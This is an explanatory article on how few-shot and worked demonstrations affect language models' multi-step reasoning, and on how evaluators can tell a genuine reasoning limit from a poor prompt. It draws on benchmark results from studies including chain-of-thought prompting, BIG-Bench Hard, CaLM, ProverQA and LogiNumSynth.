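# Few-shot demonstrations on hard multi-step reasoning, and how to tell a reasoning limit from a poor prompt

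## What demonstrations are and what their failure to help might mean

A large language model is a computer program that takes a text, called the prompt, and produces a likely continuation one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. A user can give it a task by describing the task or by placing a few solved examples before the question, so that the natural continuation is a solution of the same kind. Each solved example is called a demonstration, or sometimes an exemplar or a shot.

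*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), which introduced OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model GPT-3, established the standard terms. A zero-shot prompt contains an instruction and no demonstrations, a one-shot prompt contains one demonstration, and a few-shot prompt contains several, typically 10 to 100 in the paper's experiments and usually one to ten in later work. Demonstrations only add text to the prompt and don't change the model's weights, the numbers set in training.

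The shot gain is the difference in accuracy on the same questions with and without demonstrations, and it is easy to measure. Evaluators often sort the questions by difficulty, for instance by the number of steps a solution needs. If the demonstrations help on short problems but not on the longest ones, evaluators first need to check what the demonstrations contained before concluding that the model cannot reason that far.

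### One problem, three prompts

The table shows one two-step problem as a zero-shot prompt and as two different 3-shot prompts.

| Prompt | Text the model receives |
|---|---|
| Zero-shot | A cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more. How many apples does it have? Answer: |
| 3-shot, answers only | Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3. How many balls has he? Answer: 11. A shelf holds 12 books; Ana takes 4 and returns 7. How many books are there? Answer: 15. A bus carries 18 people; 9 get off and 5 get on. How many ride on? Answer: 14. *Then the cafeteria problem.* |
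| 3-shot, worked | The same three problems, with these answers: "2 cans of 3 make 6. 5 + 6 = 11. Answer: 11." "12 − 4 = 8. 8 + 7 = 15. Answer: 15." "18 − 9 = 9. 9 + 5 = 14. Answer: 14." *Then the cafeteria problem.* |

The apples and tennis balls come from *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022). In the paper's illustration, the model answers 27 after a demonstration that gives only the answer, and correctly answers 9 after one that also shows the working. A chain of thought is the series of steps a model writes before its answer.

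The two 3-shot prompts lead to different computations. After answer-only demonstrations, the model has to produce the final number at once, so it must do both the subtraction and the addition in a single pass through its layers. After worked demonstrations, it first writes that 23 − 20 = 3, and can then use the 3 in the text for the next step.

### What a demonstration can convey

A demonstration may carry up to five kinds of information:

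- the answer format, such as a bare number after the word "Answer"
- the set of allowed answers, such as yes and no
- the kind of input to expect, such as short stories about quantities
- a procedure for the solution, such as updating a running total after each event
- a rule that the model does not know, such as the meaning of an invented arithmetic sign

Information about the format, the allowed answers and the kind of input helps a model give an answer that it can already work out, and this can change its score a great deal. In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) gave an OpenAI model, text-davinci-002, yes-or-no questions from the StrategyQA dataset with no demonstrations. Accuracy was 12.7% with one closing phrase to draw out the answer and 54.3% with another. Guessing would give about 50%, so most of the difference must come from whether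 the output could count as a yes or a no at all.

Demonstrations could extend a model's reasoning only by supplying a procedure or a missing rule. A procedure breaks a problem that is too long for one pass into short enough steps, and a rule supplies a premise without which the model can't reach the answer, however long it reasons. Answer-only demonstrations convey these implicitly at best, since the model would have to infer the method from a few questions and answers. When such demonstrations fail on a long problem, the model may never have received the method.

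### Learning a task or locating one

There are two competing explanations for GPT-3's few-shot gains. Brown and colleagues attributed some of the gains to learning from the examples. Their best evidence was a set of artificial word puzzles. GPT-3 correctly removed stray punctuation from between the letters of a word 8.26% of the time with no demonstrations, 45.4% with one, and 67.2% with a hundred. Its success rate at restoring a word whose letters had been rotated rose from 3.66% with no demonstrations to 37.9% with a hundred. These puzzles are unlikely to occur in training text, so GPT-3 appeared to learn them from the prompt. Brown and colleagues did not claim this for every task, but placed tasks on a spectrum, with translation at the end where the skill must come from training.

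Demonstrations barely helped GPT-3 with one puzzle in the set, reversing the letters of a word. It scored 0.09% without demonstrations and 0.44% with a hundred. Reversal seems simple, and a hundred examples make the rule clear, but GPT-3 receives text as tokens that average about 0.7 of a word, so its input does not list the letters one by one. This may explain the failure, but the flat score is not enough to tell whether it does.

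Reynolds and McDonell (2021), in *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models*, proposed that demonstrations mostly help a model locate a task it has already learned. They tested French-to-English translation, scored by BLEU, a measure of overlap with reference translations. On the larger of their two models, the original GPT-3 prompt scored 18.7 with no demonstrations and 27.9 with ten. A simpler prompt, with just the names of the two languages and colons, scored 33.3 with no demonstrations. Adding one demonstration lowered its score to 27.6, apparently because the model treated the example as part of a continuing story.

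This shows that a low zero-shot score can come from a poor prompt, and that a demonstration can hurt performance. It is weaker evidence about learning in general, because nobody would expect a model to learn French from ten sentences. The two explanations fit different tasks. If demonstrations locate a task the model already knows, a score that doesn't improve may mean that the instruction had already located it, whereas if they teach the task, it means the teaching failed.

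In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) tested six language models, from 774 million to 175 billion parameters, on 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets. They used two scoring methods for each model and usually gave 16 demonstrations. Replacing the correct labels with random ones lowered accuracy by only 0 to 5 points. Replacing the example inputs with unrelated sentences lowered scores by 3 to 16 points in most set-ups, and using random English words as labels lowered them by 5 to 16 points under the ordinary scoring method. Most of the benefit of demonstrations therefore came from showing what inputs and answers look like.

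The finding has exceptions. On one financial dataset, random labels lowered one model's score by nearly 14 points, and Min and colleagues cite later work in which systematically reversed labels substantially reduced performance. Their tasks also do not require a written derivation, so the result cannot be assumed to hold for worked demonstrations.

### Worked demonstrations, and one sentence in their place

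Wei and colleagues wrote eight worked demonstrations by hand and used them across several sets of arithmetic word problems. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems, the demonstrations more than doubled the accuracy of the largest GPT and Google PaLM models. On single-step problems, accuracy rose very little or fell. Accuracy also stayed near the answer-only baseline in two controls, one with a row of dots in place of the steps and one with the steps after the answer. The models therefore needed to produce useful intermediate results before the answer, not just extra tokens.

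The best-known reversal came the same year, when Suzgun and colleagues assembled BIG-Bench Hard, 23 tasks from the larger BIG-Bench collection on which no reported model had yet beaten the average human rater. The tasks range from evaluating logical expressions to following objects as people swap them. *Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) recounts that models had failed many of these tasks with ordinary few-shot prompts. With three worked demonstrations per task, PaLM passed the average human rater on 10 of the 23 and OpenAI's Codex on 17, figures repeated in *Reactor Mk.1 performances* (2024). For most of the tasks, it would therefore have been wrong to read the earlier failures as a limit on Codex's reasoning, since the model itself had not changed.

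The three demonstrations may have taught the model less than intended. In *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains*, Schaeffer, Pistunova and colleagues (2023) reran the tasks on Codex with worked demonstrations rewritten so that the steps were nonsensical but the final answers stayed correct. On average, these did nearly as well as valid demonstrations and better than answer-only prompts. At least three of the original task prompts already contained logical errors. Some of the altered demonstrations kept useful material, such as the order in which to evaluate "not", "and" and "or". Still, a good part of the gain seems to come from getting the model to write steps at all.

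The form of the steps matters too. *Chain of Code* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2023) also used three demonstrations per task, but solved them with short programs. A Python interpreter ran the lines it could, and the language model supplied the results of the rest. This method scored 84% on BIG-Bench Hard, 12 points above ordinary chain of thought. Some of the gain comes from the interpreter, which doesn't make arithmetic mistakes.

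Kojima and colleagues removed the demonstrations. They added the sentence "Let's think step by step" after the question, let the model write out its reasoning, and then asked for the answer in a second prompt. The results below are percentages for text-davinci-002. MultiArith is another set of multi-step word problems.

| Prompt | MultiArith | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| No demonstrations | 17.7 | 10.4 |
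| Two demonstrations, answers only | 33.7 | 15.6 |
| Eight demonstrations, answers only | 33.8 | 15.6 |
| No demonstrations, one added sentence | 78.7 | 40.7 |
| Two worked demonstrations | 84.8 | 41.3 |
| Eight worked demonstrations | 93.0 | 48.7 |

An evaluator who had tried only answer-only demonstrations would have seen a gain of about five points on GSM8K and no further gain from increasing the examples from two to eight, which would have looked like the model's limit. Yet adding one sentence to the prompt produced about four fifths of the gain over the zero-shot score that eight worked demonstrations did. The model could already carry out much of the procedure, but the earlier prompts had not gotten it to do so. Getting a model to show an ability it already has, by prompting, fine-tuning or other means, is called elicitation. Developers now train reasoning models to write long chains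 of thought unprompted, which makes the added sentence largely unnecessary.

BIG-Bench Hard no longer separates strong models. Kazemi, Fatemi and colleagues (2025) noted in *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* that leading models scored above 90% on it, and that some of its questions had shortcuts or so few options that guessing helped. They replaced each of the 23 tasks with a harder one, revising it until two reference models both scored below 70%. At release, accuracy on the new benchmark was 23.9% for the best general-purpose model and 54.2% for the best reasoning model. By the harmonic mean, an average that a few very low task scores pull down, they scored 9.8% and 44.8%. Scores have since risen quickly, and Gemma 4, a 2026 Google model with 31 billion parameters and openly available weights, scores 74.4%.

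Low scores on the new benchmark also need care, because similar scores can come from different kinds of failure. In *What Makes a Latent Thought Valid?* (2026), OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS 20B has an accuracy of 19.1%, close to the 20.3% of Llama 3.3 70B. But the scorer could extract no answer from 58.3% of the GPT-OSS outputs, against 4.3% for Llama. Among the answers it could extract, GPT-OSS was right about 46% of the time and Llama about 21%. The 46% probably overstates GPT-OSS's accuracy, since the outputs with no extractable answer may well belong to harder questions.

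### Four meanings of "cannot reason this far"

The inference from failed demonstrations still has some value. In its strongest version, an evaluator supplies three correct worked demonstrations, the scorer can read the answers, the model has room to finish, and each difficulty level has enough questions to reveal a gain. The demonstrations raise accuracy on easy problems but not on hard ones. The model evidently has the format, the rule and the procedure, since it uses them on short problems, so it must lack the ability to carry the procedure through on long ones.

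That is a reasonable hypothesis, though longer problems may call for something the short examples never showed. Accuracy can also be so near zero that a real improvement hardly registers, a floor effect. And "cannot" may stand for any of four claims:

- the model fails under this prompt
- it fails under every prompt tried
- it fails even after more thinking or fine-tuning
- no model of this architecture could succeed, as a matter of proof

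A recent experiment shows how far apart they are. Rivadeneira Quintero (2026), in *Don't Train It, Write It*, tested small models on BIG-Bench Hard, including its shuffled-objects task, in which people repeatedly swap items and the model must work out who ends up with what. The results here are percentages for Google's Gemma-3-1B-it, which has about a billion parameters. The prompting rows use 250 public questions per level, and the last two rows use newly generated ones.

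| Condition | 3 objects | 5 objects | 7 objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 33.3 | 20.0 | 14.3 |
| Three demonstrations, answers only | 30.0 | 21.6 | 14.8 |
| Three worked demonstrations | 57.6 | 19.6 | 16.4 |
| Worked demonstrations plus the algorithm in words | 48.4 | 22.4 | 17.6 |
| Fine-tuning | 100.0 | 24.8 | 15.6 |
| New weights written by an AI agent | 99.8 | 99.8 | 99.2 |

With answers only, the model was at chance on all three levels. For three objects, the failure was specific to that prompt, since worked demonstrations raised the score to 57.6%. (Wei and colleagues had seen gains only in models of around 100 billion parameters, so worked demonstrations now help much smaller models.) For five and seven objects, worked demonstrations did not help, and the model failed under every other prompt tried, including one that spelled out the algorithm. With only 250 questions, however,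 the test could have missed a true gain of two or three points.

Fine-tuning, which adjusts a model by further training on examples, completely solved the version with three objects but left performance with seven at chance. The failure at seven therefore persisted across changes in both prompt and elicitation method. A failure is a reasoning limit, relative to the variations tried, if it persists when the prompt, the scoring, the thinking budget (the number of tokens allowed before the answer) and the elicitation method have all varied. This case comes close, but Rivadeneira Quintero used one fine-tuning method, LoRA, with a fixed training budget. Longer or different training might have done better.

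Then an AI agent wrote new attention heads and neurons into the model's existing layers, and accuracy rose to 99% or more at every level. These figures are averages over the three sessions that produced a working addition; two others ran out of time. The result shows that the model has enough layers to track seven objects without writing any steps, so a lack of layers does not explain its earlier failure. It does not show that the original weights had a hidden ability, because the agent enlarged the network.

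A claim about the limits of an architecture needs a mathematical argument. Pan and colleagues cite a 2024 theorem by Merrill and Sabharwal about transformers, the design behind nearly all current language models. A transformer with a fixed number of layers, answering without written steps, cannot solve certain inherently serial problems for all input sizes, because the computation they need grows with the input while the number of layers does not. Deciding whether two points in a network are connected is one such problem. The theorem rests on standard assumptions of complexity theory, and it does not imply that a particular model must fail at seven objects or even seventy. Writing out a chain of thought also relaxes the restriction, since each new token requires another pass through the layers. The theorem therefore applies most directly to answer-only prompts and does not support the claim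 that a model that failed after three worked demonstrations had reached a limit of its architecture.

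## Logic and causal questions graded by difficulty

Getting evidence that a particular model has reached its limit requires experiments that vary both the demonstrations and the difficulty of the questions. Three experiments do this for causal and logical reasoning. In one, demonstrations helped several models most on the hardest questions. In another, they lowered the average score at every difficulty level, even though the two experiments had some models in common.

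### Causal questions, from discovery to counterfactuals

CaLM is a benchmark of 126,334 questions about cause and effect, in English and Chinese. In *Causal Evaluation of Language Models*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2024) used it to test 28 models released between 2020 and 2023, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and several versions of GPT-3 and Llama 2. They sorted the questions into four levels, with causal discovery at the bottom and the three levels of computer scientist Judea Pearl's "ladder of causation" above it.

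A discovery question is about whether one thing causes another. An association question is about the probability of Y = y among cases where X happens to equal x, written P(Y = y | X = x). An intervention question is about the probability of Y = y when someone sets X to x, written P(Y = y | do(X = x)). These two probabilities can differ. For example, students who choose to review every day may also be more motivated, and making other students review every day would not give them that motivation. A counterfactual question is about what would have happened in a past case if X had been different.

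Chen and colleagues tried nine prompts on each model. The basic prompt has no demonstrations, and the 3-shot prompt adds three short, standardized examples. A separate prompt contains worked demonstrations. The table gives the 3-shot gain over the basic prompt in percentage points, averaged over the models. Each level contains two to eight question types, and the last column is the unweighted average over those types.

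| Level | Example question | Lowest and highest gain | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Does how often students review affect their exam scores? | at most 0.8; 9.0 | at most 3.4 |
| Association | What review frequency goes with good exam preparation? | 5.5; 6.2 | 5.9 |
| Intervention | If I review every day, will my exam scores improve? | 5.4; 25.0 | 14.9 |
| Counterfactuals | If I had gone to a party instead of reviewing, would my scores have been good? | at most 0.2; 29.3 | at most 11.9 |

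Some entries are upper bounds because the study's summary gives gains only for the two most helpful prompts on each type of question. Where the 3-shot prompt is not one of them, its gain can't exceed that of the second most helpful prompt. The counterfactual average leaves out writing causal explanations because the summary has no figures for that type.

In these results, demonstrations help more with intervention and counterfactual questions than with the two simpler levels. This doesn't necessarily mean they improve causal reasoning. Seven of the 21 types include probability calculations, all in the upper two levels, and the three types with the largest gains are among them. Short examples show a model how to state a numerical answer, and Chen and colleagues observe that models follow the required format more often when given examples.

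The highest score on questions about indirect effects, where a treatment works through an intermediate variable, was 73.3%, from the 13-billion-parameter model Koala with three examples. GPT-4 scored lower under every prompt. Koala is unlikely to understand indirect effects better than GPT-4, so its higher score suggests that something other than better reasoning is involved. The examples probably gave it some cue about the form or typical values of the answers.

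The study also reports two findings that seem to contradict each other. Prompts do little to improve performance in complex causal scenarios, but additional examples help more as tasks get harder. Difficulty means something different in each. In the first, a scenario is complex if the training data contain little about it and common sense can't settle it. In the second, difficulty depends on the causal level, whether the question is mathematical, and whether the answer is a calculated probability.

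Chen and colleagues also rate each type of question in the same study by how easily models can handle it, and this third grading reconciles the two findings. The average 3-shot gain is at most 3.9 points on the five easy types with reported figures, 15.0 points on the twelve hard types, and at most 4.3 points on the three very hard types. Extra examples therefore help most on hard questions and much less on easy or very hard ones. Because the ratings are based on model performance, they are not an independent scale of difficulty, but they do identify the questions on which examples fail.

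The first of the three very hard types is deciding whether observational data are enough to estimate a causal effect. No model averaged above 49.9% on it, about what guessing would give on a yes-or-no question. The other two require calculating probabilities. The probability of necessity is the chance that an outcome would not have occurred without its cause, given that both occurred. The probability of sufficiency is the chance that the cause would have produced the outcome, in cases where neither occurred. On sufficiency, the third-best model averaged only 4.6%, and several models' scores did not change from prompt to prompt, which is a clear floor effect.

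With worked demonstrations, GPT-4 scored 46.8% on sufficiency and 50.2% on necessity, compared with averages of 12.6% and 14.5% across prompts. It could do a good part of the calculation once it had seen the steps written out. An evaluator who had only the 3-shot result for sufficiency, a gain of at most 0.2 points, might wrongly conclude that GPT-4 cannot do the task. That conclusion may well hold for most of the other models on the prompts tried, since worked demonstrations raised the average sufficiency score by only 6.9 points, even with GPT-4's large improvement included.

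The strongest models generally did better with worked demonstrations than with short ones. Across the benchmark, GPT-4 scored above 70% with worked demonstrations and below 60% with three short examples. GPT-3.5-Turbo scored 59.8% and 52.6%, respectively. Claude 2 came second under five of the prompts but 24th out of 28 with three short examples. The short examples may have led these models to answer at once instead of writing out some reasoning first. If so, the gain from three short examples understates what demonstrations can do for a strong model, especially on questions that need several steps.

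### Logical deduction with and without eight worked examples

An experiment with ProverQA, a set of logic questions, comes closer to isolating the effect of the demonstrations. Each question gives some facts and rules in plain English, and the model must judge whether a statement is true, false or uncertain. As a simple example, if Alice is diligent and diligent people finish their work, then the statement "Alice finishes her work" is true. The easy, medium and hard levels differ in the number of inference steps.

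In *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*, Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested twelve open-weight models with no demonstrations and then with eight worked ones. They repeated the 8-shot test five times with random variation and averaged the results. The table gives the shot gain at each level in points and the accuracy on hard questions in percent.

| Model | Easy | Medium | Hard | Hard accuracy, 0-shot and 8-shot |
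|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 2.4 | 5.3 | 18.0 | 56.5; 74.5 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 4.1 | 12.9 | 16.7 | 58.3; 75.0 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 2.8 | 4.8 | 15.9 | 59.3; 75.2 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 1.0 | 10.9 | 15.7 | 62.5; 78.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.7 | 3.0 | 8.4 | 55.0; 63.4 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 1.5 | 3.1 | 5.1 | 82.0; 87.1 |
| Gemma-4-4B | 13.2 | 19.7 | 8.7 | 61.5; 70.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.7 | 15.6 | 4.8 | 53.0; 57.8 |
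| Gemma-4-2B | 14.7 | 8.6 | 3.6 | 49.0; 52.6 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 14.9 | 9.8 | −0.8 | 45.5; 44.7 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 4.7 | 3.1 | −1.8 | 73.3; 71.5 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 1.3 | 1.3 | −1.4 | 87.3; 85.9 |

Both the zero-shot and 8-shot prompts seem to include a request for a chain of thought, so the gains come from the added examples. The instructions tell the model to return two JSON fields, "reasoning" and then "answer". Qiu and colleagues print this prompt with a demonstration in it, but they state that they keep the instruction text fixed across conditions, so the zero-shot prompt should have contained the same request.

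The examples could still have helped with things other than logic. If the scorer finds no valid JSON, it takes the first character that looks like an option letter, which could come from anywhere in the text. The models had at most 2,048 tokens for each answer. A model that has seen eight compact proofs is less likely to break the format or run out of space on a long problem. Counting the malformed and unfinished answers at each level would show how much these effects contributed.

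For the larger Qwen2.5 models and Llama-3.1-70B, the gain from examples grows steadily with difficulty. These models already score above 90% on easy questions without examples, so there is little room to improve. For Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-4-4B, the gain peaks at the medium level. The two smallest models gain most on easy questions and little or nothing on hard ones.

Three models have no gain on hard questions, for different reasons. Gemma-4-31B has the highest zero-shot score at that level, 87.3%, so it evidently did not need the examples. Qwen3.5-2B scores 45.5%, compared with about 33% for guessing among three options. It gained 14.9 points on easy questions, so it could use the format and style of proof in the examples, but this did not carry over to longer deductions. This result comes close to supporting the strong version of the inference from failed demonstrations. However, Qiu and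 colleagues had switched off the Qwen3.5 models' thinking mode, which writes a long chain of thought before answering, so the experiment doesn't show what Qwen3.5-2B could do with it on. Qwen3.5-9B, at 73.3%, had room to improve but didn't. Its loss of 1.8 points is small enough to be chance.

Qwen2.5-72B needed eight demonstrations to reach 75.2% on hard questions. Two newer models less than half its size, Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.5-27B, score 87.3% and 82.0% without any demonstrations.

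### Correct demonstrations that distract

Qiu and colleagues ran the ProverQA experiment mainly to find out whether a correct demonstration can still do harm. They added irrelevant facts to the demonstrations and shuffled the order of the premises. For example, next to "Alice is a famous musician" they might add that Bob is one too. The written reasoning and the answer stayed the same and remained valid, and the test questions did not change.

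With all eight demonstrations altered, no model lost more than 0.8 points on easy questions. On hard questions, Qwen2.5-14B fell from 74.5% to 67.6%, Llama-3.1-70B from 75.0% to 69.7%, and Qwen2.5-72B from 75.2% to 71.5%. All three remained well above their zero-shot scores. Llama-3.1-8B fell from 57.8% to 51.9%, slightly below its zero-shot score of 53.0%. Gemma-4-31B lost 1.3 points and Qwen3.5-27B lost 0.5 points.

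With cluttered examples, Llama-3.1-8B gained 9.1 points on easy questions and lost 1.1 on hard ones, but with cleaner versions of the same examples it gained 4.8 points on hard questions. An evaluator who tried only the cluttered examples could have mistaken the loss on hard questions for a limit of the model's reasoning.

Qiu and colleagues added irrelevant numbers to sixteen demonstrations of math word problems. Llama-2-7B's accuracy fell from 79.0% to 69.6% on simple problems and from 50.5% to 28.2% on complex ones. The 13- and 70-billion-parameter versions did not lose accuracy on the complex problems. The small model may have learned from the examples that every number matters, or the longer, messier text may have made the method harder to pick out.

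Qiu and colleagues explain the harm by separating a demonstration's correctness from its utility. Let R(D) be the error rate on the test questions when the prompt contains the set of demonstrations D. The utility of one demonstration is the error rate without it minus the error rate with it:

utility of i = R(D without i) − R(D)

A correct demonstration has negative utility if removing it reduces the model's errors. Suppose the model gives the demonstrations weights that add up to 1, and let m be the total weight on the altered ones. Removing an altered demonstration of weight w changes m to (m − w)/(1 − w). With four altered demonstrations out of eight and equal weights, m drops from 0.50 to about 0.43. If errors on clean questions increase with m, every altered demonstration is harmful, even if it is correct. The same demonstration could be useful if the test questions were cluttered in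 the same way.

Qiu and colleagues tested whether demonstrations work better when they resemble the test questions, using the simpler task of judging whether sentences from film reviews are positive or negative. They reworded sentences by adding a negation, so that "I can say" became "I can't say", and corrected the labels. With 32 reworded demonstrations, Llama-2-7B's accuracy fell from 100.0% to 56.9% on ordinary sentences but rose from 48.0% to 88.7% on reworded ones. Most other models also did better when the demonstrations resembled the test sentences, though the two 2-billion-parameter models did much worse.

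On the reworded sentences, Llama-2-7B scored 93.6% with no demonstrations and 48.0% with 32 correct, ordinary demonstrations. Accuracy can fall sharply when the examples differ systematically from the questions, even if the model answers those questions well without examples. Testing hard problems with easy examples could cause the same kind of drop.

### Logic and arithmetic varied separately

In both experiments so far, harder problems may differ from easier ones in several ways at once. For *LogiNumSynth*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) wrote a program that generates problems and lets them set the logical and numerical difficulty separately. Each problem has fifteen facts and fifteen rules, not all of them relevant, and a question about one number. In one easy problem, a rule and a fact imply that Ed "stacks" Claresta. A second rule then implies that he "hampers" her, and a third sets his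 "reported" value to 9 × 3 + 9 = 36. The words are random, so knowledge of the real world does not help.

Problems with easy logic take one to three steps and use rules with a single condition, while those with hard logic take four to six steps and use rules with two or three conditions. Easy numbers range from 1 to 10. Hard numbers range from −100 to 100, and the model may also have to add, subtract or compare the results of two calculations. Each of the four combinations of logic and number difficulty has 500 problems.

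Liu and colleagues tested 29 models with no demonstrations and with three. The table gives the shot gain, in points of answer accuracy, for 13 of the models and for the average of all 29.

| Model | Easy logic, easy numbers | Easy logic, hard numbers | Hard logic, easy numbers | Hard logic, hard numbers | 0-shot accuracy when both are hard (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.2-3B | −5.4 | −7.0 | 6.4 | 1.0 | 3.0 |
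| Llama3.1-8B | −1.6 | −2.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 5.0 |
| Phi4-mini-instruct | −13.8 | −33.2 | −12.8 | −7.6 | 7.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −10.6 | −18.2 | 4.0 | −10.0 | 15.6 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | −11.8 | −44.4 | −1.4 | −21.2 | 36.2 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | −6.6 | 13.8 | 2.0 | −1.4 | 2.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | −3.4 | 19.0 | −8.4 | −6.6 | 11.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | −6.8 | −8.0 | 0.2 | 1.8 | 72.2 |
| GPT-4o | −1.8 | −2.8 | 9.2 | 4.6 | 38.8 |
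| DeepSeek-V3 | −3.2 | −5.4 | −10.4 | −15.6 | 68.0 |
| Phi4-reasoning-plus | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 65.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.8 | −0.8 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 92.6 |
| GPT5-mini | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 94.4 |
| Average of all 29 | −2.2 | −4.4 | −0.7 | −2.2 | 26.7 |

On average, then, demonstrations did slight harm everywhere. One reason they did not help is that the zero-shot prompt left them little to add. It already contains definitions of facts, rules and relationships, an instruction to reason step by step, and a three-line sample of the required summary. (In the sample, the last step derives the value 15 but the final answer is 37, which can't have helped either.)

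Some models lost far more than the average. Qwen2.5-14B dropped from 68.4% to 24.0% on easy logic with hard numbers, and Phi4-mini-instruct from 33.4% to 0.2%. Liu and colleagues suggest that examples may divert a model's attention on complex problems, but these losses occurred on problems with only one to three logical steps. Another possibility is that the models copied a terse style from the demonstrations. The program's reference solutions put a whole calculation on one line, such as −71 × −92 − 57 = 6475. If the demonstrations looked like this, a model that would otherwise have worked out the multiplication in stages might have tried to write the result directly. This would explain why losses were larger on average with hard numbers than with easy ones, but not why Qwen3-8B gained 19 points on easy logic with hard numbers. Comparing output lengths with and without demonstrations would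 be a simple test.

Demonstrations hardly changed the scores of the reasoning models Phi4-reasoning-plus, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT5-mini. DeepSeek-R1 and GPT5-mini had almost no room to improve, since both scored above 90% at every level. Liu and colleagues also built an extremely hard set with seven to ten steps, on which GPT5-mini scored 54.8% and DeepSeek-R1 38.5%, but they tested it only without demonstrations. The Phi4-reasoning-plus result is more informative because the model scored 65.4% on the hardest of the four levels with or without demonstrations, so they made no difference even where about a third of its answers were wrong.

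Without demonstrations, 13 of the 29 models scored below 10% on the hardest level. Adding demonstrations changed these scores by between −7.6 and 2.8 points. With scores this low, demonstrations could have improved many individual steps without producing many more correct final answers.

### Right answers and right steps

Liu and colleagues measured process accuracy as well as final-answer accuracy. They used another model, Qwen3-8B, to extract the steps from each output, then checked whether the facts in each step satisfied the rule and whether the conclusion was correct. A model with a wrong final answer gets partial credit for the intended steps it derived, while a complete and correct alternative route gets full marks.

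Process accuracy and answer accuracy can move separately. With three demonstrations, Qwen3-1.7B's process accuracy on the easiest problems rose from 13.0% to 31.5%, while its answer accuracy rose only from 76.8% to 80.6%. The model probably reasoned much as before but reported its steps in a form that the checker could follow. Phi4-mini-reasoning answered 65.2% of these problems correctly, but its process accuracy was 4.8%. It is unlikely to have reached so many correct answers with almost no correct steps, so its low score probably also reflects how it reports its work.

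On hard logic with easy numbers, five demonstrations raised Llama3.2-3B's answer accuracy from 14.0% to 25.8%, but its process accuracy only from 0.2% to 1.1%. The higher answer accuracy is weak evidence of better long deductions, because the numbers in these problems are small and some rules just copy a value, so a model can often reach the right answer without the right derivation. When both logic and numbers were hard, its answer accuracy stayed at about 3%.

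The nominal number of steps can also be a misleading measure of a problem's difficulty. DeepSeek-R1 took two steps to solve a problem that was meant to take five, and Liu and colleagues accepted the shortcut as correct. In another problem, a model computed 26,047 instead of 25,913, but the last rule took the smaller of two numbers, so the error did not affect the answer.

Liu and colleagues tested six models with each number of demonstrations from zero to five. Qwen3-8B's accuracy on easy logic with hard numbers was 60.8% with no demonstrations, and 56.8%, 81.0%, 79.8%, 62.0% and 81.6% with one to five. An evaluator would have reported a gain of 19 points using three demonstrations but only 1.2 points using four. With 500 problems, swings this large are unlikely to be sampling error, and they suggest that the content or order of the demonstrations matters more than their number. Phi4-reasoning-plus,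 by contrast, stayed between 65.2% and 65.6% on the hardest level regardless of the number of demonstrations.

### Why examples help one model and not another

In ProverQA, the gain from demonstrations depended more on a model's zero-shot accuracy at a difficulty level than on the level's label. The twelve models and three levels make 36 pairs. Eight demonstrations added an average of 11.8 points in pairs where zero-shot accuracy was between 55% and 75%. They added 2.4 points where it was 90% or more and 2.5 points where it was below 55%, though only three pairs fall in the below-55% group. Some of the difference between groups is due to noise, because a zero-shot score that is low by chance makes the gain look larger.

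This explains most of the differences between models. The larger Qwen2.5 models score in the middle range only on hard questions, where they gain most. Llama-3.1-70B is just inside the range on medium questions, at 74.3%, and well inside it on hard ones, so its gain is large on medium questions and larger on hard ones. Llama-3.1-8B is in the range on easy and medium questions but falls below it on hard ones, so its gain peaks on medium questions. Gemma-4-31B is never in the range and gains almost nothing. Gains should peak in the middle range if examples make each step somewhat more reliable, because a small improvement per step changes the final score most when that score is not close to 0% or 100%.

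However, examples don't always help a model that has room for improvement. Qwen2.5-14B started from 56.5% on hard ProverQA questions and gained 18.0 points, but on LogiNumSynth's easy logic with hard numbers it started from 68.4% and lost 44.4 points. Qwen2.5-7B likewise gained 8.4 points on hard ProverQA questions and lost 10.0 on LogiNumSynth's hardest level. The cause is uncertain because the two experiments differ in the number of examples, the instructions and the tasks. But someone who had only the LogiNumSynth results would wrongly conclude that examples can't help Qwen2.5-14B with multi-step deduction.

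## Small three-example tests and what they can establish

LogiNumSynth has 500 problems at each level, but many tests are far smaller. People who have just trained or adopted a model often write a few dozen questions, test the model on them with and without three examples, and compare the scores. Similar scores could mean that the examples had no effect, that they helped on some questions and hurt on others, or that the test was too small to show a gain.

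### Forty questions and a threshold set in advance

Agaram 2.5B is a language model with 2.53 billion parameters that a team of three trained from scratch, mostly on Tamil text, and released in October 2026. Kumaresan, Madhusudhanan and Kezendirane (2026) report in *அகரம் / Agaram 2.5B* that the model failed every multi-step reasoning question in an informal set of 60 prompts. Before considering extra training for reasoning, they checked whether a better prompt would be enough.

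The test had 40 arithmetic word problems and questions on logic, ordering and sequences, each with one checkable answer. The model answered them directly, then with an instruction to think step by step, and then with three worked demonstrations. The team decided beforehand that a prompt had to raise the score by at least six questions, with p below 0.05, to count as a success. This rule applied to two checkpoints (copies of the model saved late in training), one of which became the released model. An older preview model served as a comparison.

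When a program could not extract an answer from a reply, two AI systems, Claude and Codex, graded the reply separately. The table shows the number of correct answers out of 40. Where the graders disagreed, it shows both counts.

| Checkpoint | Direct answer | Step by step | Three worked demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 700 (released) | 14 | 16 or 17 | 17 |
| Step 1,029 | 14 | 14 | 17 or 18 |
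| Preview model | 12 or 14 | 15 or 20 | 15 or 17 |

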